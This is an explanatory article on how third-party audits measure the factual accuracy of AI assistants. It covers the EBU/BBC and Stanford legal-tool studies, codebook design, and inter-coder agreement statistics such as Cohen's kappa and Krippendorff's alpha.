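# Third-party audits of factual accuracy in AI assistants

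## What an accuracy audit measures

An accuracy audit of an AI assistant tests how often a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini gives people false or misleading information. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and universities all publish such audits, and their results can seem to contradict each other. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses they marked. About seven months later, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best assistant correctly answered 95.6% of questions about same-day news. Newer products probably account for part of the difference, but the design of the audits explains much of it. The journalists marked open-ended responses for sourcing and context as well as factual accuracy,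 while the researchers in the later study checked whether each assistant had picked the right one of five options.

### Assistants, models and outside auditors

An assistant is the product people use, which combines a language model with a search tool, standing instructions, filters and an interface. The model is the language model alone, which outsiders usually reach through a programming interface (API). Confusing the two can distort a result more than almost any other mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. An auditor who tested only the model and published the result as the accuracy of "ChatGPT" would be describing something few people use to follow the news.

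Suzgun and colleagues sent their questions through APIs with each company's own search turned on, which comes close to testing the consumer product but leaves out its interface. The EBU and BBC tested the free consumer versions, reasoning that most people use those. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the paid versions are.

In a third-party audit, an organization that does not build the assistant designs the test, runs it and publishes the results. Developers who test their own products know exactly which version produced a response and can draw questions from records of what users ask, but they also decide which results the public sees. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argues in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". Outside auditors, however, usually have to guess what people ask, and they may not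 notice if a company changes the product partway through the test.

### The choices behind an error rate

An error rate is a fraction, and the auditor chooses what to count in its numerator and denominator. In an invented example, a user asks when a town's footbridge reopened. The assistant replies that the bridge closed in March 2024 after a flood, that the council voted in June to rebuild it, that the work cost £3 million, that the bridge reopened on 14 May 2026, and that cyclists may use it. Four of the five claims are true, but the council's final accounts put the cost at £4 million.

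| Scoring rule | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count each claim separately | 1 of 5 claims | 20% |
| Fail the response if any claim is false | 1 of 1 response | 100% |
| Fail the response only for an error that would seriously mislead the user about the reopening | 0 of 1 response | 0% |
| Check only the reopening date against an answer key | 0 of 1 response | 0% |
| Count each claim, but take the council's 2024 estimate of £3 million as the truth | 0 of 5 claims | 0% |

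An audit can legitimately count either claims, to measure how much of the text is true, or responses, to measure how often a user is told something false. Longer responses are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a response of *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, that is about 23% for five claims and 40% for ten. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad source can affect several claims, so the true figure would usually be lower. But an assistant that gives longer responses can still look worse than one with the same error rate per claim. If the audit counts claims instead, padding a response with trivial truths improves its score.

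The threshold for an error matters just as much. The EBU and BBC's 45% covers only responses with significant issues, and the share rises to 81% when lesser issues are included. The 45% also includes problems other than false claims. Sourcing errors, meaning missing, wrong or unsupportive citations, were the largest category, with significant problems in 31% of responses, and they can occur even when every claim in a response is true. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20% of responses. That figure is closer to how often assistants get the facts wrong, though still not an exact measure.

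An audit's error rate also depends on the population of questions that its sample is meant to represent. Excluding sourcing issues, the EBU and BBC found significant issues in 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 48% of responses about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An auditor could change the overall rate substantially just by changing the mix of questions. A rate from hard questions is useful for finding weaknesses, but it estimates how often ordinary users meet errors only if they ask those questions in those proportions.

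Auditors also need a standard of truth tied to a date, because correct answers can change. The EBU and BBC's questions included the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which rose as rescuers worked, so a figure that was correct on Monday could be wrong by Friday. Sources can also disagree at the same moment. One of Suzgun and colleagues' questions asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources gave 10–12%, and a system that answered from the English sources was marked wrong. This fairly tests whether a system can find what a particular article reported, but it is harder to determine whether the answer was false.

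Auditors must also decide how to count refusals. If an assistant gets six questions right, gets two wrong and declines to answer two more, its error rate is 20% of all ten questions, 25% of the eight it answered, or 40% if refusals count as failures. An assistant can improve its score by refusing when unsure if refusals are excluded, or by guessing if they count as failures. The choice barely affected the EBU and BBC's result, because assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Suzgun and colleagues had a related problem with answers that their software could not read. They retried each one up to three times and marked it wrong if it was still unreadable. By their own classification, about 9% of all errors occurred when the system found the right information but delivered it in the wrong format.

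### Validity and reliability

A measurement can lack validity, reliability, or both. A test is valid if it measures what its authors mean it to measure, and reliable if running it again under the same conditions would give the same result.

Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice scores show that a test can be reliable without being valid for every use readers make of it. Over 14 days, the top three systems' scores varied little, with a standard deviation of one to two percentage points. But when the team removed the answer options from one later day's questions, average accuracy across the six systems fell from 86.9% to between 70% and 71%. The multiple-choice score consistently measures how well a system picks the right option, but it also consistently overstates how well the system answers open questions. The team presents the score as an upper bound.

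An audit can also measure the right thing unreliably. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked repeated responses to 22 of them, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Much of what they read was accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. If an auditor used the same well-chosen questions and careful checkers but ran the test on only one day, the final rate would depend partly on which day it was. Markers also add variation, since two journalists reading the footbridge response could easily disagree about whether a wrong cost is a significant issue.

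Repeating the test more times and publishing an interval around the rate will deal with a result that varies from day to day. Repetition won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, because it only makes that measurement more precise.

The EBU and BBC recorded significant accuracy problems in 20% of responses. Suzgun and colleagues' systems were wrong about 29% to 30% of the time when they had to answer without options, according to the language models that marked them. So their study has the higher error rate, despite its 95.6% headline figure. The comparison is rough because their questions sought fine details from particular articles, their six systems included an older and smaller one, and "significant" is a more forgiving standard than "incorrect". Even so, it shows that the difference between the two headline figures is not evidence that assistants have improved.

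### Who runs the audits

Publishers have the most direct stake. Assistants use their reporting, sometimes without permission, and sometimes misquote it under the publisher's name. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Publishers also have a financial stake. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study for the AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The EBU and BBC used their findings to call for more control over how assistants use publishers' work. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page about the project, EBU members are pressing regulators to enforce existing law.

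Because of that interest, the participating broadcasters began their prompts by telling the assistant to use their own material where possible. This tests how assistants represent a broadcaster's journalism better than it tests what they tell users who make no such request. The broadcasters' involvement also had an advantage, since few people are better placed than Radio France's journalists to judge whether a quotation attributed to Radio France is genuine.

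Fact-checkers are practiced at weighing evidence, and their standing depends on a reputation for impartiality. Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, so readers who distrust the marking can redo it. But fact-checkers stand to lose if the public comes to rely on chatbots for fact-checking. Consumer groups test assistants on behalf of users, much as they test other products, and have reason to focus on questions where a wrong answer costs money or harms health. They also run campaigns, which bad results can strengthen.

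Academics gain most from new, reproducible findings. Suzgun and colleagues released their code and data. Two of the eight researchers list an affiliation with Together AI, a company that sells access to AI models, though nothing in the results suggests that this mattered. Scale also influences academic work more subtly, because a team that wants to score 12,600 answers automatically will lean towards questions with one short, checkable answer.

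Firms that sell evaluations need customers, who may include the developers whose products they rank. They also have a commercial reason to keep their questions secret, which stops developers from training on the test but also stops outsiders from checking it. Regulators may be able to demand information that nobody else can get. They need findings that will survive a company's challenge, which favours narrow questions and well-documented procedures.

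An auditor's interest in the result is a reason to look at which questions the auditor asked and what it decided to count, though the interest does not make a number wrong.

### How many people get news from assistants

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 American adults in August 2026, 15% said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 65% said they never do, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news.

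International figures are of a similar size. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% globally, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. In six countries that the institute has followed since 2024, the share rose from 3% to 6% to 9%, according to Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Growth is uneven. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported from the institute's data that news use was not rising in the UK or the US. This appears to conflict with Pew's American figures, but the institute asked about weekly use and Pew asked about use "at least sometimes". The institute also published its results two months before Pew began its survey.

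News is also only a small part of what people ask about. Simon reports that 18% of respondents in the six countries had used AI in the past week to answer factual questions, and that 57% had seen AI-generated answers in search results. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. But only 8% use chatbots for election information, according to Van Green (2026) in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

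Three-quarters of the people in Simon's survey who used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers. Yet Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure can't replace an audit because it counts people instead of responses and can include only the errors that users noticed or thought they noticed.

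The surveys are more useful to an auditor for deciding what to test. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, asking follow-up questions was the most common use (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) and summarising it (34%). However, the EBU and BBC scored answers to single questions, as did Suzgun and colleagues.

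## Error categories and codebooks

Researchers were counting errors in newspapers long before anyone audited an AI assistant. Their surveys show how hard it is to agree on what an error is. They are also the obvious source for comparing how often assistants and journalists get things wrong.

### Surveys of newspaper accuracy

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley, an American journalism professor, took 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and wrote to the people quoted in them to ask what was wrong. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) calls this the first accuracy audit of the country's newspapers. The method relied on those people knowing whether a story had their name, job and words right. Stray reprints a table of past surveys in which Charnley's results cover 591 stories, 46% of which contained at least one error.

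Charnley's successors recorded misquotations, misspellings and wrong names, ages, titles, addresses, times and dates. In 1967 Fred Berry separated such objective errors from subjective ones, where every fact may be right but the story still misleads, for example by leaving something out or overplaying one point. Studies have disagreed about where the boundary falls. Berry treated misquotation as objective, but Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, classed it as subjective after finding that misquotation complaints were mostly about matters of judgment. That change made 63% of the errors in his study subjective, compared with 53% under Berry's rule.

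Tillinghast also asked reporters about the alleged errors, which most earlier researchers had not done. People quoted in 270 stories from two San Jose newspapers had found errors in 47% of them. The reporters disputed 78% of the errors attributed to their own copy. They accepted 46% of the objective errors but only 5% of the subjective ones. Neither group was neutral, since the reporters were defending their work and the people quoted cared how they came across. But such a wide gap suggests, as Tillinghast concluded, that many subjective "errors" were differences of opinion. An AI assistant can't contest its marks, so an audit that includes subjective judgments needs another check on them, such as a second coder.

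Scott Maier's 2005 survey, the largest of these, covered 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers. Sources found a factual error in 48% of the stories they returned. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the figure rises to 61% when subjective errors are included. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) mistakenly reported the 61% as the share of stories with factual inaccuracies. Readers make the same mistake when they take the EBU and BBC's 45% as the share of responses containing something false.

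Accuracy results also depend on whether a study counts errors or stories containing errors. Berry's sources reported 1.52 errors per story and found at least one in 54% of stories. A year later, William Blankenburg's sources reported fewer errors per story, 1.17, but found at least one in a larger share of stories, 60%.

In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) extended the method to Europe. They collected 200 articles from each of ten regional dailies and sent each article to its main source with a six-page questionnaire, which also asked the source to rate the seriousness of any error from 1 to 7.

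| | United States (Maier) | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories returned | 3,287 of 4,800 | 504 of 1,000 | 154 of 1,000 |
| With a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| With a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average severity of factual errors | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Swiss newspapers had the highest factual error rate but the mildest errors. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may have been less willing to let small mistakes pass. They treat the Italian results as exploratory because few people replied. Severity also varied widely by error type. Swiss sources rated a wrong name at 3.6 and a misspelling at 1.7, though each counts as one error in the overall rate.

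Comparing these figures with the EBU and BBC's 45% doesn't show how reliable assistants are relative to newspapers. The people who marked the newspapers knew the facts at first hand, and the errors they reported were mostly minor. The journalists who marked the assistants counted only issues that could materially mislead a user, but they also penalized poor citations, which were not a category in the newspaper surveys. The studies also covered different subjects.

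Auditors need a human baseline, coded by the same rules, to interpret an assistant's error rate. An auditor could ask journalists to answer the same questions with sources, giving them perhaps 20 minutes for each. The auditor would then remove formatting that reveals who wrote each answer, mix the two sets and have the same coders mark them all. If the coders found significant issues in 10% of the journalists' answers, an assistant's rate of 45% would look very poor. If they found them in 40%, most of the 45% would probably reflect hard questions or strict marking. Without a baseline, an audit can compare assistants with each other or track them over time, but it can't show whether people would be better off asking someone else.

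### The EBU and BBC's list of failures

In October 2025 the EBU and BBC published a Toolkit to accompany their study. It sorts the problems their journalists found into 38 "failure modes" in seven groups: accuracy (eight), direct quotes (four), context (three), telling opinion from fact (two), editorializing (one), sourcing (fourteen) and operational issues (six), such as refusing a legitimate question or replying in the wrong language. The eight accuracy failures are closest to what most people mean by an error.

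| Failure | Example from the Toolkit |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | ChatGPT named Shropshire as a place where poultry had to stay indoors because of bird flu. No such order applied there, and the cited BBC article did not mention one. |
| Lack of fidelity to sources | Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items". The cited White House page presented them as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. |
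| Out-of-date information | Copilot gave NATO 30 members and left out Sweden, which had joined in 2024. |
| Wrong chronology | In June 2025, Copilot described two astronauts as due back in February 2025. They had already returned. |
| Wrong cause | Copilot implied that the reaction to Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute led him to resign as an adviser to Donald Trump. There was no evidence for this. |
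| Wrong scope | ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe. It was the number for the UK alone. |
| Wrong entities or relations | ChatGPT confused the Gulf of Mexico with the Persian Gulf. |
| Faulty reasoning | Perplexity concluded that Musk had not given a Nazi salute because one Georgian news site had no information about it. |

The other groups cover responses that would pass a check of their individual facts. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the true proportion was 25 out of 29. The Toolkit treats this as a failure of context. Direct quotes have a separate group because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime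 minister, as saying "stupid trade war" when he had called it "a very stupid thing to do".

The EBU and BBC state that the failure modes are "not mutually exclusive". Copilot's answer about NATO relied on a 2023 article, so it fits both out-of-date information and, in the sourcing group, out-of-date sources. ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", a policy that did not exist either. The Toolkit lists this under fabricated facts, though it would fit equally well under hallucinated links.

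Overlapping categories do no harm in a checklist, but adding up their rates overstates the number of bad responses. In the main study, 31% of responses had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems, but only 45% had a significant problem of any kind, so at least 6% must have had both.

Adding up individual flags is unreliable because the total depends on how finely the codebook divides each subject. The codebook has fourteen failure modes for sourcing and one for editorializing, so a single bad link could produce three flags, while an assistant that inserts its own opinions into an answer gets only one. The safest headline figure is the share of responses with at least one problem above a stated threshold. An auditor can still publish the category rates, with a warning that they overlap.

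### Writing a codebook

The Toolkit is good at helping people notice problems, but to count them consistently, an auditor needs a codebook with rules precise enough that a coder working only from the text would assign the same codes as the people who wrote it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the full rules used to grade AI tools for legal research, and several are worth copying.

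A codebook first defines the unit that coders mark, such as a whole response or a single claim, because every other rule depends on it. Coders who mark claims also need a rule for dividing sentences. One workable rule is to split a sentence wherever one part could be false while the rest stayed true, so "the mayor resigned in March over the budget" contains three claims: that she resigned, when, and why.

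Codes should be mutually exclusive, which is easiest to achieve by asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one. A coder who must choose between "out of date" and "bad source" for Copilot's NATO answer will have to pick arbitrarily, but could easily answer "was it true?" and "did the source support it?" separately. Where two codes could still apply to the same question, auditors need to decide which takes priority. Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, if a response makes one important claim without a citation and cites an unsupportive source for another, coders give the whole response the code for the unsupportive source, which is the more serious error.

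A severity threshold works better as a test than as an adjective such as "significant", because people are more likely to agree about whether a user who relied on the error would act differently or come away with the wrong answer to the question. Some cases will still be difficult. ChatGPT told Spain's RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the cited source suggested that he lacked "preparation", and RTVE's journalist considered the difference very relevant. The Toolkit misspells Bardella's name twice when describing this case. Charnley's respondents would have reported the misspelling as an error, but almost any severity threshold would not count it.

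The codebook must also specify the date for judging whether a claim is true, normally the day the assistant gave the response. Coders often work weeks after an auditor collects the responses, so they need saved copies of the relevant pages. They can use later evidence, but only to establish what was true on that date.

Rules on permitted evidence set where coders may look and which source prevails when two conflict. They also need to separate whether a claim is true from whether it accurately relays the cited source. The Toolkit's definition of accuracy covers both, but Copilot relayed its 2023 article accurately and was still wrong about NATO. An assistant can also misreport a source and happen to be right.

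Some claims can't be settled with the permitted evidence. When Switzerland's SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that appeared in neither of its two cited sources, and the evaluator found them almost impossible to verify. Without a "cannot tell" code, strict coders will mark such claims false and generous coders will accept them. With the code, the auditor can report the error rate as a range. If 10% of claims are false and coders can't settle another 5%, the rate is between 10% and 15%.

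Borderline examples often help coders more than definitions do, because they show how to apply a category when its definition leaves room for doubt. Magesh and colleagues imagine a response that states a constitutional right to interracial marriage, then a right to same-sex marriage, and cites only the Supreme Court's 2015 same-sex marriage decision. They count both claims as supported, because the decision also discusses the earlier case on interracial marriage. If the first claim were about the exclusion of evidence at trial, the citation would support only the second claim, and they would code the response as lacking support.

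Finally, auditors need to pilot the rules. Two or more people code the same small batch independently, compare results and rewrite whatever caused the disagreements. They should then try the new version on fresh responses, because coders who have just discussed a batch will agree about it even if the rules are still unclear. Once the main coding starts, the codebook should stay fixed. If a change is unavoidable, coders have to apply it to the responses they have already marked.

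### Coding one answer

In another invented example, a user asks on 3 November 2026 whether the Marlow Street swimming pool is open and what it costs. The assistant replies that the pool reopened in September, an adult swim costs £5.20, under-16s swim free, the pool opens at 6:30 on weekdays, and a leaking roof caused the closure. Every claim except the last has a citation.

The auditor assesses each claim separately. Coders use only the council's website and the local newspaper to decide whether the claim was true on 3 November, then check whether the cited page supports it. They rate a false claim as serious if it would lead a user to make a different decision, and as minor otherwise.

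| Claim | What the coder finds | Correctness | Citation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool reopened in September | The cited council notice gives 14 September | True | Supports it | – |
| An adult swim costs £5.20 | The cited price list dates from April; the price rose to £5.60 in October | False | Supports it | Minor |
| Under-16s swim free | The cited price list limits this to school holidays | False | Does not support it | Serious |
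| The pool opens at 6:30 on weekdays | The timetable confirms this, but the cited page is about the gym | True | Does not support it | – |
| A leaking roof caused the closure | The council mentions only "essential repairs", and the newspaper gives no cause | Cannot tell | None | – |

Two of the five claims are false, so the error rate is 40%, or 60% if the roof did not leak. The response as a whole fails because a parent might arrive with three children and have to pay for all of them. Two of the four citations do not support their claims, though one of those claims is true.

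A second coder might reasonably call the wrong price serious, since the user asked about the cost. Adding a rule that price errors under 10% are minor could settle this, and a pilot should lead to revisions of this kind.

The same answer could receive seven flags from the Toolkit's list. The price is out-of-date information from an out-of-date source. The claim about under-16s has the wrong scope, misrepresents its source and isn't supported by it. The opening time cites a page that doesn't support it, and the cause of the closure has no source at all. All seven flags are defensible, but the total is a poor description of an answer with two false claims.

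### Scoring correctness and support separately

Magesh and colleagues built their codebook to test advertising claims. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal publishers, were selling AI tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the technique cut hallucinations to nearly zero. But the companies used the word "hallucination" differently. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while LexisNexis was promising that its citations linked to real documents.

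The team wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a judgment, and 22 rested on a false premise.

Coders first decided whether a response was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they then checked whether its sources supported its main claims. The two codes combine into three outcomes:

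- An accurate response is correct and its sources support it.
- An incomplete response is a refusal, or is correct but lacks citations for its main claims.
- A hallucinated response is incorrect, or is correct but cites a source that does not support it.

The second check catches failures that a simple test of truth would miss. A tool might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. A lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would be embarrassed. Checking only that cited cases exist would miss other failures, because a citation can be "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it leads to a real document and still be wrong. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, LexisNexis's tool offered a real case that another judge had decided.

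The codebook has two weaknesses. Coders checked whether citations supported a response only if the response was correct, so the results can't show how often citations failed overall. The swimming pool answer would be coded as incorrect, and its two bad citations would not be recorded. The codebook also has no severity threshold, so any false statement, however trivial, makes a response incorrect.

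That second choice penalizes long answers. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters tool, gave a hallucinated response to 33% of questions, against 17% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. But its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, a tool that hallucinated in 17% of 219-word answers would do so in about 26% of 350-word answers. On that rough calculation, length could account for about half of the gap, though the true share is probably smaller because errors cluster.

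To check the coding, a fourth person coded a random sample of 48 responses without seeing the original codes or discussing them with the other three coders. The final outcomes matched in 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77 after correcting for chance. This is a better test than most because the fourth coder had only the written rules to go on. But it covers only the three combined outcomes, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed on source support.

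Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its responses accurate, compared with about 42% for Westlaw's tool. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 43%. Magesh and colleagues reached GPT-4 through its API without any search tool, so they compared finished products with a model alone. They did not test lawyers, so their results don't show whether a junior associate would have done better than a 17% hallucination rate.

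The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool. It tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own guides and checklists for lawyers. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), critics objected that this product was not comparable to LexisNexis's general research tool. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. In Thomson Reuters's *AI on Trial*, a company executive wrote that Ask Practical Law AI was designed to decline questions outside its material, and predicted that a follow-up with the Westlaw tool would have positive results. The two sides still disagree about whether the company granted access just before or just after publication.

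Thomson Reuters had a point about Ask Practical Law AI. The tool gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, but many of those were refusals that its designers intended. That rate is weak evidence of how well the company's main research tool works. But limited material doesn't excuse the hallucinations in nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete responses. The follow-up also did not confirm the company's prediction. Westlaw's tool gave more than twice as many accurate responses as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

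LexisNexis's chief product officer objected to the definition, telling LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. Both figures could be right under different definitions. The wider definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs a cited case to exist and to support the argument, but readers can't evaluate the company's figure without its codebook.

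The rates are now out of date. The journal version, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), reports the same tests, which ran from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by the end of that April. LLRX describes fairly consistent improvement with each generation of models since. The team chose difficult questions to test whether hallucination was a solved problem, as the advertising implied, and found that in spring 2024 it was not. They did not intend the rates to estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary work.

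## Measuring agreement between coders

In the study of legal research tools, coders agreed 85.4% of the time, but kappa was 0.77 because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians disagree about how to correct for chance, which matters most when one code is rare, as errors often are in accuracy audits. The same codes can then count as "fair" agreement on one coefficient and "almost perfect" on another.

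Auditors measure agreement because an error rate is of little use if it depends on who did the coding. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio treat coded data as reliable if researchers can show that coders agree on the categories.

### Why percent agreement misleads

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand and worth publishing, but hard to interpret alone. Suppose one coder carefully checks 100 responses and finds errors in 6, while another marks all 100 as correct without reading them. They agree on 94%. If the careful coder had found errors in half of the responses, agreement would have been 50%, even though the other coder did nothing differently.

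The number of codes also affects how often coders agree by chance. Two people choosing at random will agree half of the time with two codes but only a fifth of the time with five. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) adds that percent agreement has no meaningful zero, since coders would disagree about every item only if they were working together.

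The following invented result shows how the main coefficients deal with this. Two coders independently mark 100 responses.

| | Coder B: no error | Coder B: error |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: no error | 90 | 4 |
| Coder A: error | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two coders check the same 100 responses and each flags six as containing errors, so each would publish an error rate of 6%. They agree on 92 responses, but of the ten that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only two. The true error rate is 2% if only those two contain errors, and 10% if all ten do.

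### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Several coefficients share one formula:

coefficient = (*p*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>a</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate *p*<sub>e</sub>.

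The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. He estimated chance agreement from how often each coder used each code. In the example, both coders chose "no error" 94% of the time. If they had chosen codes independently of each other and of the content of the responses, they would have agreed on "no error" in 88.36% of cases (0.94 × 0.94) and on "error" in 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06). Chance agreement is therefore 0.8872. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29.

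For the same number of disagreements, kappa is lower when coders agree about how common each code is, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider disqualifying. If the eight disagreements all went the same way, so that coder A found two errors and coder B found those two plus eight more, kappa would rise slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31. But coder B would plainly be stricter than coder A, which is a systematic problem that the auditor should fix.

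Cohen's kappa also handles only two coders, but in 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a version for any number. It scores each response by the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders mark an error and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so that response scores one third. With *r* coders, of whom *r*<sub>ik</sub> give response *i* the code *k*, the score is Σ<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>ik</sub>(*r*<sub>ik</sub> − 1) / *r*(*r* − 1), and *p*<sub>a</sub> is the average score over all responses. Chance agreement is Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>, where π<sub>k</sub> is the share of all coders' codes that are *k*.

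Fleiss' kappa pools how often the coders use each label, so a stricter coder can't raise the score. With two coders it equals Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955, so its name is slightly misleading. In the example it also comes to 0.29.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, built his coefficient from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders, two codes and no gaps in the data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version:

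α = 1 − (*n* − 1)*o* / (*n*<sub>0</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub>)

In this formula, *n* is the number of codes assigned, *o* is the number of responses on which the coders disagree, and *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the number of times they used each code. In the example, two coders marking 100 responses assign 200 codes, 188 "no error" and 12 "error", so alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (188 × 12), or 0.29.

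With such simple data, alpha barely differs from Fleiss' kappa. Its advantages appear when codes have an order or when some are missing. Most audits that grade severity have ordered codes, such as none, minor and serious, and a disagreement between "none" and "serious" is worse than one between "none" and "minor". Fleiss' kappa treats them alike. The general form of alpha gives each disagreement a weight, δ<sup>2</sup>:

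α = 1 − (*n* − 1) Σ *o*<sub>ck</sub>δ<sup>2</sup><sub>ck</sub> / Σ *n*<sub>c</sub>*n*<sub>k</sub>δ<sup>2</sup><sub>ck</sub>

Both sums run over every pair of different codes *c* and *k*. For unordered codes, every weight is 1. For ordered codes, δ is the number of times coders assigned any code ranked between the two, plus half the number of times they assigned each of the two. If coders used "none" 120 times, "minor" 50 times and "serious" 30 times, the distance from "none" to "minor" is 60 + 25 = 85, and the distance from "none" to "serious" is 60 + 50 + 15 = 125. Squaring these distances gives confusing "none" with "serious" about 2.2 times the weight of confusing "none" with "minor".

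The choice of weights can greatly change the result. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look, on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 with ordinal weights but 0.48 with weights that counted all disagreements equally, because most disagreements were by a single point. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the codes, since it would be easy to pick the higher figure afterwards.

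In the same example, the five raters made only 159 of the 200 possible judgments. Alpha uses whatever pairs of codes exist and weights each pair within a response by 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of people who coded that response, so that heavily coded responses don't dominate the result. A response with only one code is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha therefore suits audits in which dozens of journalists each mark a different, partly overlapping batch.

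### Gwet's AC1 and the problem of rare errors

If the coders in the example had agreed on 46 correct responses and 46 errors, and still disagreed about eight, percent agreement would have stayed at 92%. But chance agreement would have fallen from 0.8872 to 0.5, and kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.84. When nearly every response is correct, coders would agree on most of them by chance. In the original example, this leaves only 11 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the eight disagreements remove eight of those points. With an even split, 50 points are available, so the same eight disagreements lower kappa much less. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox.

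Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when raters almost always agree. The statistician Kilem Gwet regarded this as a defect. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters examined 125 people for a trait. They agreed that 118 had it and disagreed about the other seven. Agreement was 94.4%, yet Scott's pi was slightly below zero, which would mean that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

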